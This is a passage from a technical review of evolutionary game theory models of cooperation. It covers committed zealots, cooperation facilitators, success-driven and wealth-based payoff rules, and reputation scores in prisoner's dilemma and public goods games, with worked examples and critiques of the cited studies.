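| 2 | 31% | 8% | 55% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% | 98% |

Under weak selection, cooperation spreads because zealots can convert defectors but never switch themselves. At b = 0.1, a defector that compares its payoff with an ordinary cooperator's switches 49% of the time, while a cooperator that compares its payoff with a defector's switches 51% of the time. A defector also switches 49% of the time after comparing itself with a zealot. The gains from zealots outweigh the small net losses between ordinary cooperators and defectors, and each convert goes on to convert others. At b = 10, a defector almost never copies a zealot, and the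 few who do soon return to defecting.

The process is slow even when it succeeds. If each player makes one comparison per time unit, zealots who make up 10% of the population at b = 0.1 need about 16 time units to convert half of the defectors and about 130 to convert 99% of them.

Zealots can gain when others follow their example. If nobody does, zealots who make up 10% of the population earn −0.16 each. At b = 1 they earn 0.33, because another 20% of the population contributes, and at b = 0.1 they earn 2. Wherever defectors remain, each still earns 0.4 more than a zealot.

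Tunstall (2024), in *How Social Network Structure Impacts the Ability of Zealots*, obtained the same formula from a model of opinions instead of a game. People in the model adopt the opinion of a random acquaintance, but one of the two opinions is weaker, so their chance of adopting it is multiplied by a factor F below 1. If a share z of the population never gives up the weaker opinion, that opinion's total share settles at z/(1 − F), or at 100% if that is smaller. Setting F to exp(−0.4b) gives the result above, so cooperation under weak selection behaves like a slightly weaker opinion. If F is 0.99, which corresponds to b = 0.025 in the running example, a single person who never gives up the weaker opinion can keep its share at about 10% on average in a population of 1,000.

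### Zealots under weak and strong selection

Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, studied a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earns T > 1, and all other payoffs are 0. The population is infinite and well mixed, with y zealots, who always cooperate, for every ordinary player. Ordinary players update their strategies by the Moran rule and can copy zealots. The chance that a player is copied is proportional to 1 − w + w × payoff, where the selection strength w runs from 0 to 1.

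All ordinary players end up cooperating if

T ≤ 1 + y/w

With T = 1.5, for all ordinary players to cooperate there must be five zealots per 100 ordinary players at w = 0.1 and 50 at w = 1. Some ordinary players still cooperate when there are fewer zealots. With ten zealots per 100 at w = 1, Masuda's formula gives 20%.

Without zealots (players who always cooperate), Masuda's equation reduces to the replicator equation, under which cooperators die out. Cooperators survive when zealots are present because other players can copy the zealots, so cooperation never becomes so rare that nobody adopts it.

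Masuda's rule also responds differently to strong selection. It depends on the ratio between the payoffs of defectors and cooperators, including the baseline, and that ratio shrinks as everyone gets richer. In the running example, everyone ends up cooperating under this rule once more than one player in six is a zealot, however strong selection is. Under the imitation rule of the worked example, the share of zealots needed approaches 100% as selection grows stronger. How effectively zealots promote cooperation under strong selection therefore depends on the choice of rule, which is not part of the game itself.

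In one version of Masuda's model, zealots cooperated unconditionally only with some probability and otherwise updated like everyone else. Nearly all ordinary players still cooperated at w = 0.1 unless the zealots were both few and unreliable. The number of zealots mattered much more than whether they updated like everyone else one time in ten.

Masuda argues that weak selection is realistic, citing an experiment in which people failed to copy the most successful player about 30% of the time. But even that failure rate gives zealots little influence in the worked example. If players there have a 70% chance of copying someone who earns 0.4 more than they do, b is about 2.1, and 10% zealots win over only about 7.5% of the population. This figure is rough, because Masuda does not give the payoff differences behind the 30%. Zealots have more influence under Masuda's own rule. At w = 1/3 and T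 = 2, a player with the highest payoff is twice as likely to be copied as one who earns nothing, and ten zealots per 100 ordinary players lead 48% of the ordinary players to cooperate.

### Facilitators who help only cooperators

Mobilia (2012), in *Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators*, used a different kind of fixed minority. A facilitator cooperates with cooperators and gives defectors nothing. Nobody can copy a facilitator. (Constructive agents, by contrast, help everyone in the game.) In Mobilia's version of the prisoner's dilemma a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a benefit, and in a large population with a share z of facilitators

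cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff = benefit × z − cost

Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors when z exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. In an infinite population, they always win above that ratio and always lose below it.

In a finite population, chance also affects which side wins, so this threshold is not sharp. Suppose the cost-to-benefit ratio is 0.1 and a single cooperator starts among defectors. In a population of 500 with 12% facilitators, it takes over with a probability of 1.8%, compared with 0.23% if payoffs had no influence. In a population of 200 with 8% facilitators, just below the ratio, the probability is 0.03%, compared with 0.54% by chance alone. Without any facilitators, the calculated probability is less than one in ten billion. Facilitators also make cooperators and defectors coexist for longer before one side wins.

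Unlike zealots, facilitators change which strategy has the higher payoff, so strong selection helps them once there are enough of them. Zealots rely on people who do not follow payoffs closely. *Discriminatory or Samaritan -- which AI is needed for humanity?* (2023) compares the two approaches using artificial agents in a human population playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Agents that helped everyone raised human cooperation more than agents that helped only cooperators when selection was weak, and the order reversed when selection was strong. Facilitators also need to know who cooperates.

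### Is there a critical mass?

The worked example has no critical mass, meaning a size below which a minority changes little and above which it tips the whole population. Ordinary cooperators increase in proportion to zealots, so at b = 1 each additional 1% of zealots adds about 2% of ordinary cooperators until everyone cooperates.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, studied three two-player games with the same imitation rule and a well-mixed population. They found a tipping point only in the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the partner's choice. In simulations of 10,000 players at b = 10, cooperation among ordinary players jumped from almost nothing to 100% once zealots made up about 15% of the population. In their equations for an infinite population, the tipping point is higher, at about 0.4 zealots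 per ordinary player. Chance fluctuations may let a finite population tip with fewer zealots. The equations give a tipping point of only 0.08 at b = 1, and none at b = 100 within the range they studied.

In the prisoner's dilemma, zealots had little effect under strong selection (b = 10) and a gradual effect under weaker selection. In the hawk-dove game, where the best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner, Cardillo and Masuda found that zealots made ordinary players cooperate less under strong selection and more under weak selection. The decrease occurs because ordinary players settle at a mixture in which cooperating and defecting give the same payoff. If that mixture contains 50% cooperators and 20% of the population are zealots, only another 30% will cooperate, so zealots replace ordinary cooperators.

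They also tried Masuda's earlier updating rule and reported a critical mass of 0.3 zealots per ordinary player in all three games, whatever the selection strength. But their table gives 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma. Solving their equations for that game gives a threshold of w/2, which is 0.5 at w = 1 but only about 0.25 at the strongest selection they plotted. Cooperation also rises continuously up to that threshold, steeply but without the sudden jump that occurs in the stag hunt. At w = 0.49, 19% of ordinary players cooperate when there are 0.1 zealots per ordinary player, and 63% when there are 0.2.

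A linear public goods game, where every contribution counts equally, resembles the prisoner's dilemma, so there is no barrier for zealots to push the population over. A public goods game that pays out only if enough people contribute is closer to the stag hunt, which does have such a barrier.

### Stubborn cooperators on a square lattice

All the results so far come from well-mixed populations, where zealots mostly promote cooperation or have no effect on it. Zhang (2022), in *Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation*, found that on a square lattice stubborn cooperators reduce cooperation more than stubborn defectors do.

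Zhang simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a grid of 100 by 100 players, with the same payoffs as Masuda's. Stubborn cooperators and defectors occupied random places on the grid and never changed strategy. Every other player looked at its four neighbours and copied the one that had earned the most, if that was more than its own earnings. With a small probability, it chose at random instead.

Without stubborn players, cooperators first decline and then recover as their surviving clusters expand. At T = 1.3, adding only stubborn defectors slowed the recovery but did not change the final level of cooperation, while adding stubborn cooperators lowered that level. At T = 1.4, both kinds reduced cooperation. A mixture of 250 stubborn cooperators and 500 stubborn defectors, together 7.5% of the grid, prevented the recovery, and enough stubborn cooperators alone also prevented it.

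The defectors that gather around a stubborn cooperator cause this. When T = 1.3, a cooperator at the corner of a block of cooperators has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. A defector next to it with no other cooperating neighbour earns 1.3, so it copies the cooperator and the block grows. If that defector also touches a stubborn cooperator, it earns 2.6 and keeps defecting. The corner cooperator doesn't switch either, because its neighbours along the edge of the block earn 3, so the block stops growing there.

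An ordinary cooperator in the same place would cause this problem only briefly. Alone among defectors it earns nothing, so it would soon copy one of them, and the defector that had been exploiting it would go back to earning 1.3 and join the block. A stubborn cooperator never switches, so defectors can exploit it indefinitely. Zhang describes the result as a wall that keeps clusters from merging. Clusters can grow around a stubborn defector, because it only takes up a space and nobody can exploit it.

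The same mechanism can operate in the public goods game. Suppose cooperators and defectors meet at a straight border on a lattice with r = 4, at which cooperators can survive without help. A cooperator at the border earns 9.4 from its five groups, and the defector facing it earns 5.6. At b = 2, a defector who compares the two payoffs switches to cooperation almost every time. If two zealots are placed diagonally behind the defector, on the side away from the border, each shares two groups with the defector and none with the cooperator. The defector's payoff therefore rises to 8.8, while the cooperator's is unchanged. The defector then switches only 77% of the time, and the chance that the cooperator switches to defection rises from 0.05% to 23%.

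Zhang also let stubborn players update like everyone else with a small probability. A probability just over 1% was enough to bring cooperation among the ordinary players close to its level without stubborn players, because stubborn cooperators outside the clusters became defectors and stopped benefiting others. These small lapses remove most of the harm stubborn cooperators do on Zhang's lattice, but they hardly matter in Masuda's model because zealots are beneficial there.

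### Why the models disagree

Zhang and Masuda reach opposite results with the same payoffs, so the payoffs cannot explain the difference. Their models differ in how much players cooperate without zealots. In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma or linear public goods game, ordinary players do not cooperate at all without them, so zealots cannot reduce their cooperation. On Zhang's lattice, clusters of cooperators already sustain a high level of cooperation, and a minority that interferes with these clusters can lower it.

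The copying rules also differ. Zhang's players copy the richest neighbour and almost never anyone poorer, which is close to infinitely strong selection. Hardly anyone copies an isolated stubborn cooperator under this rule, so its contributions benefit defectors without converting them. The worked example shows how little influence zealots have under such strong selection, even without a lattice.

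*How Committed Individuals Shape Social Dynamics*, a survey by Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), helps to separate the two causes. It describes a study in which Wang and Sun (2023) added committed cooperators to the public goods game itself. These players always increased overall cooperation in unstructured populations, but in spatial populations a moderate number reduced it and only a large number increased it. The survey also covers a model by Sharma and colleagues in which players can opt out of a prisoner's dilemma. In that model, simple bots that always cooperate promoted cooperation on lattices as well, provided that imitation was weak.

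A lattice alone therefore does not make zealots harmful. Selection must also be strong enough to keep players from copying them. Shen and colleagues conclude from Wang and Sun's work that the harm occurs mainly in spatial populations. This fits the public goods game but not the hawk-dove game, where zealots displaced ordinary cooperators in a well-mixed population. In both cases, cooperation would exist without zealots, and defectors do better because of them.

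### Thresholds, opinions and unconditional cooperators who evolve

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, studied well-mixed stag hunts with many players, in which cooperation pays only if a group has enough cooperators. A minority of zealots made it easier for cooperation to get started but lowered the level at which it settled, probably because zealots first help groups reach the threshold and then make additional contributors less necessary. In infinite populations, zealots could also create stable outcomes that the game does not otherwise have, including full cooperation. In small populations, zealots either had little effect or consistently helped cooperation.

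Shela and Arefin, in *Social viscosity with zealots*, added committed players (zealots) to models of five standard explanations of cooperation, including repeated encounters, reputation and networks. Zealous cooperators pushed these systems towards full cooperation or destabilised them. Zealous defectors could stabilise a mixture of cooperators and defectors when cooperation depended on repeated encounters or reputation.

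*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) models committed players who influence others by what they say as well as by what they do. Each player on a network has an action in a public goods game and an opinion about cooperating, and the two influence each other. Without committed players, the network settled into separate clusters of cooperators and defectors, with opinions divided along the same lines. When 15 well-connected players held firmly to the view that people should cooperate and kept sharing it, everyone ended up cooperating. Contributing silently would have had no effect, because in a linear game one player's contribution does not change whether another gains by contributing. This agrees with the replicator result that when players respond only to their own payoffs, a committed minority needs some other way to influence them.

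None of these models explains where zealots come from. Masuda notes that they would not evolve within the game, and suggests that they may not care about material payoffs or may value cooperation differently. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026), by contrast, unconditional cooperation is an evolving strategy in a public goods game, so the number of cooperators is not fixed but depends on their payoffs. They are therefore unconditional only in the weak sense. They coexist stably with partial exploiters, whose contributions rise with those of others up to a point and then fall.

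## Simulations in which success earns a larger share

Within a single group, rewarding success rewards defection. In a group of three cooperators and two defectors at r = 3, equal shares give each cooperator 0.8 and each defector 1.8. Suppose each player's share of the next pot is instead proportional to exp(payoff), so that a player who earned 1 more gets about 2.7 times as large a share. If nobody changes strategy, the payoffs develop as follows.

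| Round | Each cooperator's share of the pot | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.07 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.7% | −0.76 | 4.14 |
| Long run | 0.2% | −0.98 | 4.47 |

The group earns 6 in every round, so the rule only moves money from cooperators to defectors. Defectors also earn more in a well-mixed population. To favour cooperators directly, the shares would have to depend on conduct, as in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2026), where neighbours' evaluations determine them. If shares depend on success, cooperators can gain only where they earn more than defectors, which requires players to keep the same neighbours, as at the borders between clusters on a lattice.

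### A share factor that grows with every copy

In Perc's success-driven game, a share factor M multiplies what a player receives from a pot. M rises by a fixed step Δ each time a neighbour copies the player and falls by Δ each time the player copies a neighbour, whatever their strategies. These changes cancel out, so the average factor in the population stays at 1.

The factor M also multiplies what a player gets back from its own contribution, so each unit contributed returns Mr/n instead of r/n. Once M exceeds n/r, a player gets back more than it contributes and no longer faces a dilemma. At r = 3 the threshold is M = 1.67, which a player passes after seven more successes than failures if Δ is 0.1.

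When neighbours copy a player with a high factor, this also affects that player's own payoff. Suppose M = 2.5 and r = 3, and count only the group centred on that player. A defector surrounded by four cooperators earns 6.0 there, but if its neighbours copy it, the pot is empty and it earns nothing. A cooperator in the same position earns 6.5, and still does if its neighbours copy it. Perc's explanation combines this feedback, known from earlier models with unequal players, with the claim that defectors adapt less well than cooperators when the factors around them keep changing.

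### How far the threshold falls

Perc simulated lattices of 200 to 1,600 players a side for 10,000 to 10 million rounds. The larger lattices and longer runs were for settings where one strategy was close to dying out. With Δ = 0.001, cooperators needed about the same r to survive as in the ordinary game, 3.74. As Δ grew, this threshold fell steeply, to as low as r/n = 0.17, then levelled off or rose slightly once Δ was comparable to the group size, because a player with a factor of 5 already takes the whole pot.

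The threshold fell at all three noise levels that Perc tried and on three kinds of network: a square lattice, a triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours, and a random regular graph, where each player is linked to four random others. The triangular lattice has many triangles of mutual neighbours and the random graph has no local structure, so the result does not depend on the geometry of the grid. Within each network, however, every player has the same number of links, so these simulations don't show what cumulative advantage does when a few hubs have many more.

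Perc also gives an equation for a well-mixed population. It would be important if it worked, because it would show a gain for cooperators without lasting neighbours. It replaces the difference between the factors of cooperators and defectors with random noise of standard deviation σ. For the fraction x of cooperators, an expansion for small noise then gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[σ²r x²(1 − 3x/2) − 1]

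Perc concludes that neither uniform population is stable, so the two strategies coexist. The equation as printed does not support this for a population of defectors, because when x is close to 0, the square bracket is close to −1 and rare cooperators decline, as in the ordinary game. The bracket can be positive only if σ²r exceeds about 15, and then only when cooperators are already common. With σ²r = 20, cooperators settle at 56% of the population if they start above about 30%, and die out otherwise. The noise is also a problem, because in this equation it favours or harms all cooperators at once, whereas differences between individual players would mostly average out in a large population. The case for the success-driven rule therefore rests on the simulations with fixed neighbours.

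### Pots that pay out more than they contain

At n = 5, a threshold of r/n = 0.17 means r = 0.85, although Perc defines the game with r greater than 1. Five cooperators would put in 5 and get back 4.25 in total. If everyone cooperated, the average player would lose 0.15 in every group, while a population of defectors would break even, so cooperation at this threshold does not solve the dilemma.

With a factor of 5, even the most successful player here gets back only 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 for each unit it contributes. Cooperators' survival at this point must therefore depend on who their neighbours are.

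The share factors also turn negative. For intermediate values of Δ, Perc found that they cluster around roughly −n/2 for unsuccessful players and n/2 for successful ones, or −2.5 and 2.5 in groups of five. If nearly all players had one of these two values, about 70% would need the upper one to keep the average at 1. In a group of five cooperators with r = 3, a player with a factor of −2.5 contributes 1 and then loses a further 7.5. Each neighbour's contribution lowers this player's payoff by 1.5, so it would do better among defectors.

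Perc argues that the rule never lends or withholds public goods, because the factors average 1 over the whole population. That would follow if every pot were the same size, but pots differ. Imagine two groups with r = 3, one of five cooperators who each have a factor of 2 and one of five defectors who each have a factor of 0. The average factor is 1. The cooperators receive 30 from a pot of 15, and the defectors' pot is empty, so the two groups together receive 15 units more than their pots contain. If successful players tend to live among cooperators, the simulated population as a whole also receives more than its pots contain, which makes cooperation look more productive than it is at the stated r.

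It is impossible to tell from the published results how much of the fall in the threshold comes from this. Wang's model, described below, is a cleaner test because every pot pays out exactly what it holds.

### Success, or only inequality?

A second model gives players unequal shares that do not depend on success. In *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, Perc (2011) gave every player a random share factor at the start and never changed it. The factor is 1 + h, where h averages 0 and, in the simpler version, is uniformly distributed between −η and η.

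The threshold still fell as shares became more unequal. On the square lattice, cooperators needed r above 3.74 when shares were nearly equal (η = 0.1), above 2.45 at η = 1 and above 0.45 at η = 10. So unequal shares alone, whoever holds them, can account for much of the Matthew effect's benefit to cooperators.

The last two thresholds are close to the values of r above which the player with the highest factor gets back more from its own contribution than it put in. That player's factor is 1 + η, so these values are n/(1 + η), which is 2.5 for η = 1 and 0.4545 for η = 10. This cannot be the full explanation, though, because the threshold hardly moved when Perc tried an exponential distribution, in which a few players have far higher factors than anyone has in the simpler version.

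Above the threshold, the exponential version produced fewer cooperators than evenly spread shares did. Cooperators also eliminated defectors over a much smaller range of r, and on the random regular graph they never eliminated them. In this game, strong inequality is worse for cooperation than moderate inequality, whereas earlier work on two-player games had found the reverse.

A low threshold means little when inequality is extreme. At η = 10, about half the players cooperated whatever the value of r, because the factors determined who copied whom, so which strategy spread was a matter of luck. Perc describes the game as essentially overridden in this range. He also warns that fixed random differences create sheltered patches where a losing strategy can take extremely long to die out, so even long simulations may show it surviving when it would eventually disappear.

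Shares can also depend on a player's position in the group. Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki (2023), in *When greediness and self-confidence meet in a social dilemma*, gave the player at the centre of each group, the organiser, a fixed portion of the pot and divided the rest equally among the neighbours. They solved this case exactly for a square lattice under very weak selection, and found that in a large population selection favours cooperation above r = 3.57 when shares are equal, above r = 4 when the organiser takes nothing, and above r = 2.5 when the organiser takes everything.

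This bias changes who else benefits from a player's contributions. The player's own return stays at r for every 5 units contributed, because everybody organises one group and joins four others. When the pot is divided equally, some of a cooperator's contribution goes to players two steps away. When the organiser takes it all, only the cooperator and its direct neighbours benefit, and on a lattice these are the players most likely to share its strategy. The gain for cooperation is large even though the bias does not depend on success.

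### One defector among a million cooperators

Perc's success-driven rule also makes defectors harder to eliminate. With Δ as small as 0.001, which barely affects when cooperators can survive, the value of r at which they take over the whole square lattice rises from about 5.5 to between 7.35 and 7.5. Just below that threshold, about one player in a million keeps defecting. In Perc's simulation of 2.56 million players at r = 7.35, defectors were still present after 10 million rounds.

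This is surprising because at r = 7.35 there is no dilemma left. Each unit contributed returns 1.47 to the player who paid it. The survivors owe their position to a rare local pattern:

- The defector itself has the highest possible share factor.
- Its four direct neighbours have the lowest possible factor.
- The eight players who surround those four have the highest possible factor, like the defector.

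The four neighbours are between the defector and the cooperators outside, and they alternate between copying the defector and copying a cooperator. Each switch lowers their own factor and raises that of the player they copied, so the pattern continues. Defection can reach the four neighbours but never gets past the ring of eight.

This protection can greatly reduce the chance that a defector switches to cooperation. With equal shares at r = 7.35, a lone defector earns 29.4 and each of its cooperating neighbours 28.8. At the noise level Perc used, a defector that compares itself with one of these neighbours switches to cooperation with a probability of 23%, so lone defectors disappear quickly. If the neighbours' factors have dropped from 1 to 0 and the defector's own factor is still 1, each neighbour earns −5 and the probability is about 10⁻³⁰.

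At Δ = 0.001, a factor takes a thousand net losses to fall from 1 to 0. The pattern is so rare because most defectors disappear long before their neighbours' factors fall that low. One defector in a million makes no difference to average payoffs, but Perc argues that its survival allows defection to spread if conditions change, whereas a population that has lost its last defector needs a mutation to get one back.

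### Success in one group or in all of them

Wang (2023), in *The role of intra- and inter-group Matthew effect in the social dilemma*, asked whether it matters where success counts. A player's share of a pot is

share = exp(wP) / (the sum of exp(wP) over the five members)

where P is the player's payoff in the previous round and w is the strength of the effect. Setting w to 0 gives equal shares, and w = 1 gives the rule in the example of three cooperators and two defectors. All shares are positive and add up to 1, so each pot pays out exactly what it holds.

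Under the within-group rule, P is the payoff from that group, so a player who did well in one group gets a larger share only there. Under the across-group rule, P is the average payoff over all five groups, so success in one group helps in the others. Wang compares the two rules to a student whose knowledge from one class may or may not be useful in the next.

Wang simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice for 100,000 rounds and averaged the results over the last 20,000. All players updated at the same time, unlike in Perc's simulations, where they took turns.

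| Multiplication factor | Success counts across all groups | Success counts within one group |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 4 | Cooperation appears if w is above about 1 | No help for cooperation |
| About 4 to 6 | Moderate w eliminates cooperation; strong w brings part of it back | Cooperation survives only above about 5 |
| Above about 6 | Less cooperation than with equal shares | More cooperation than under the across-group rule |

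The across-group rule is closest to Perc's and gives the same broad result. It helps cooperators when the pot is not very productive and helps defectors when it is. Because the accounting in this model is sound, the benefit to cooperators is the best evidence that Perc's fall in the threshold is not just a product of pots that overpay. But the rule also does more damage than Perc's. Perc found that success-driven shares left a few defectors alive, while Wang found that a moderate effect wiped out cooperators between r = 4 and r = 6, where they do well with equal shares.

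A worked example suggests why. Take a straight border between cooperators and defectors with r = 5 and w = 1, and let everyone keep the same strategy for three rounds. The total payoffs from five groups under the across-group rule are:

| Round | Cooperator one row behind the border | Cooperator at the border | Defector facing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 19.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
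| 3 | 43.4 | −1.0 | 2.6 |

Cooperators at the border start well ahead of the defectors, but they are poorer than the cooperators behind them, who have no defectors in most of their groups. The border cooperators lose their advantage to these richer cooperators, who take a growing part of the pots the two rows share. By round 3 a border cooperator earns less than the defector it faces and tends to copy it. In a real run some defectors would have switched during the first two rounds, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Wang does not explain why cooperation partly recovers when w is very large.

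A defector who switches to cooperation earns far more under the within-group rule than under the across-group rule. The group centred on a border cooperator has four cooperators and one defector. At r = 5 with equal shares, the defector earns 4 from this group and the cooperators earn 3 each. If the defector then switches, the pot grows to 25. Under the within-group rule, the player's high payoff from the last round still gives it 40% of the pot, so it earns 9.1 while the other four cooperators earn 2.7 each. Under the across-group rule, its low average payoff gives it less than 5% of the pot, so it earns 0.1.

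Wang argues that cooperation holds up better under the within-group rule when r is high because defectors who convert keep their old advantage for a while, which makes cooperation look attractive to the defectors next to them. This only happens where cooperators are already expanding and there are many converts. At low r there are few, and the rule makes defectors richer, as it did in the single group at r = 3.

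Wang let P be a weighted average of the within-group and across-group payoffs. Cooperation was high when P used either payoff alone and low when it mixed the two. When the Matthew effect was strong, even the smallest weight on across-group success removed any trace of the within-group rule.

Wang draws the policy lesson that where productivity is low, success in one part of life should carry over to others, and where it is high, success should stay in the group where it arose. One lattice of 10,000 players at a single noise level is weak evidence for this. The simulations do give a reason to doubt that the Matthew effect promotes cooperation in general, because the same rule at the same strength can create cooperation at r = 3.5 and destroy it at r = 5.

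### Stakes limited by the poorer player

In Perc's and Wang's models, successful players receive a larger share of a pool to which others contribute. Wealth can also determine how much is at stake. In *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation*, Chadefaux and Helbing (2010) studied a two-player prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice in which players keep their earnings and the stake depends on the poorer player's wealth. When a player with a wealth of 100 meets one with a wealth of 2, the stake is 2, or some fixed fraction of it. This prevents a rich player from forcing a poor one to play for more than it has, and limits how much a poor defector can take from a rich cooperator.

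In the standard setting, two cooperators earn 1 each per unit of stake, a defector earns 2 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. The simulations had 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, scattered at random. In each round, everyone played all four neighbours, then copied the neighbour who had gained the most in that round, unless their own gain was larger. To make cooperation harder, the computer also turned one random player into a defector after every round.

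Cooperation almost vanished at first, with only a few small clusters of cooperators left after four rounds. These clusters were growing after 50 rounds and covered nearly the whole lattice after 400. With the same payoffs but no accumulation of wealth, defectors tended to spread and cooperators did not recover.

The reason is that wealth grows fastest inside a cluster. A cooperator with four equally rich cooperating neighbours gains four times its own wealth each round, so its wealth grows from 1 to 625 in four rounds. A defector that met four cooperators in the first round, and none since, has a wealth of 9. If it now meets three rich cooperators, it gains 2 × 9 from each, or 54 in all, while a cooperator with a wealth of 625 and only one equally rich cooperating neighbour gains 625. With equal stakes, the defector would gain six times as much as the cooperator.

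The outcome depends on whether some cluster of cooperators survives the first few rounds long enough to get rich. Cooperation did better in larger populations because a large lattice is more likely to contain such a cluster, and one is enough to take over. When each player had eight neighbours instead of four, suitable clusters were rarer but stronger, and cooperation often did better overall. The results also held when players copied the richest neighbour instead of the one with the largest recent gain.

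Inequality became extreme in these runs, with a few players owning most of the wealth. Chadefaux and Helbing caution against reading this as an argument for inequality. They attribute the benefit to some players being able to build on earlier gains, and additional inequality helped less and less.

Wealth has a different role in Chen and Szolnoki (2016), *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games*, where a player whose wealth is below a threshold cannot join the common pot.

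### The wealth gradient at a border

Chadefaux and Helbing's players always copied the most successful neighbour, so there was no noise in their choices. *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (Lee, Jeong and Lee, 2026) adds noise and also explains why wealth has its effect when players are arranged in a ring.

Each player on the ring has two neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit of 1, and both amounts are multiplied by a small constant ε and by the wealth of the poorer partner. When a player updates, its two neighbours compete to pass on their strategies, and the one with the higher payoff is more likely to succeed. The strength of selection is β, and a small β means a lot of noise.

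If everyone is equally rich, the outcome depends on the payoffs at the border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. The cooperator behind the last cooperator earns 2(1 − c) from its two cooperating neighbours, while the defector in front earns 1 from exploiting the last cooperator. The cooperators hold the border if 2(1 − c) > 1, or c < 0.5.

Now suppose wealth falls by a factor g with each step from the cooperators towards the defectors. Set the wealth of the first defector to 1, so that the last cooperator has g and the one behind it has g². Two quantities, each measured relative to the wealth of the player who is updating, decide which way the border moves:

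pull on the first defector towards cooperation: (1 − c)g − c

pull on the last cooperator to stay one: (1 − c)(1 + g) − 1/g

The border moves towards the defectors on average when the sum of the two is positive. Solving for g gives

g > 1 / (2(1 − c))

At c = 0.5 the threshold is 1, which players of equal wealth just meet. Each cooperator near the border must be 1.25 times as rich as the next player along at c = 0.6, about 1.56 times as rich at c = 0.68, and 2.5 times as rich at c = 0.8.

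Such differences would arise because players' wealth grows at different rates. The wealth of players who always cooperate among cooperators is multiplied by 1 + 8ε(1 − c) in each time step, a growth of 2.56% for ε = 0.01 and c = 0.68, while that of players who always defect among defectors stays at 1. The border has passed through the places in between, where players cooperated for part of the time. If it retreats quickly, the difference in wealth is spread over many places, but if it retreats slowly, the difference is concentrated in a few and g is large.

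This creates a feedback loop, because a larger g also slows the retreat. Lee and colleagues combine both effects in one equation, which gives two possible outcomes for β = 100 and ε = 0.01.

| | c = 0.8 | c = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the retreat when wealth is equal | 0.29 places per step | 0.18 places per step |
| Wealth ratio that this speed would produce | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Speed at that ratio | 0.27 | 0.12 |
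| Wealth ratio that the new speed would produce | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| What happens next | The retreat continues at 0.27 | The retreat keeps slowing and the ratio keeps rising |
| Ratio needed to turn the border round | 2.5 | 1.56 |

At c = 0.8 the border settles into a steady retreat and defectors take over. At c = 0.68 no steady retreat is possible. The border slows almost to a stop, the wealth difference across it grows past the threshold, and cooperators then regain the lost ground and take the whole ring. The outcome switches at c ≈ 0.695, where the wealth ratio at the border jumps instead of changing gradually.

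Scaling stakes with wealth raises the highest cost at which cooperation wins from 0.5 to about 0.695 of the benefit. Simulations with 4,000 players agree closely with the equation. They start from a single block of 2,000 cooperators, which favors cooperation more than the random placement Chadefaux and Helbing used, because no cluster has to survive an initial collapse of cooperation.

### Why noise helps

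The critical cost of 0.695 would be higher with more noise. When selection is so strong that players never make a mistake, the critical cost is only about 0.5 + 3ε, or 0.53 for ε = 0.01, which is barely higher than without wealth.

Noise makes the border's chances of moving forwards and backwards more equal, so its net retreat slows and it wanders back and forth over the same places. Meanwhile, the players on the cooperators' side of each place get richer than those on the other side, and g grows with the time the border spends there. Once the border has stalled, it moves much like a random walk. In t steps it visits roughly √t different places and spends roughly √t steps at each, so g eventually passes any threshold. Without noise, the border retreats one place per step, and the cooperators have no time to build up an advantage unless c is very close to 0.5.

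In the simulations, larger rings also had a higher critical cost. In a small ring, defectors may spread across the cooperators' entire block before the wealth difference has built up.

On a square lattice, noise also does harm, because it breaks up clusters of cooperators and a small fragment can disappear before it has become rich. Lee and colleagues therefore found that cooperation survives the highest cost at an intermediate level of noise, β ≈ 3,000 for ε = 0.01. Szolnoki and colleagues found an optimal noise level even without wealth, on the square lattice for groups of two with equal stakes, but under a different copying rule. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the critical cost without wealth only falls as noise increases, so the benefit of noise in their model comes from wealth. Wealth makes the most difference when there is a lot of noise.

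Neither wealth model has a common pot, and Lee and colleagues leave group games for future work. In the two-player games, a rich cooperator stakes little with a poor defector but still stakes a lot with other rich cooperators. If the poorest member of a group of five set the stake for a single pot, one poor defector would shrink the pot for all the cooperators, and the mechanism that protects cooperators in these models would harm them.

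## Rewards that depend on reputation in models

A reward can depend on reputation instead of success. Such a reward favours cooperators by design, so the open questions are how large it has to be, who pays for it and how accurate the reputation scores are.

### How a score is built and used

The most common rule adds 1 to a player's score after each round in which the player contributes and subtracts 1 otherwise. Modellers usually limit the range of scores. *Reputation-Based Investment Helps to Optimize Group Behaviors in Spatial Lattice Networks* (Ding, Cao and colleagues, 2016) and *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment* (2024) both use a range from 0 to 20. A player with a score of 20 who stops contributing therefore falls to 0 after 20 rounds.

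Other rules make the size of each change in reputation depend on the player's history. In *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (2025), a player who keeps contributing gains less reputation each time, and their reputation drops suddenly if they switch to defection. A player who keeps defecting loses less each time, and gains a lot when they start contributing again.

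The score can enter the game at several points:

- The share of the pot: players with higher scores receive more of it.
- A bonus: in *Behavioral observability and reputational-preference–based rewarding mechanism promotes cooperation in spatial social dilemmas* (2020), cooperating neighbours earn an extra reward if their scores are above the average of all neighbours.
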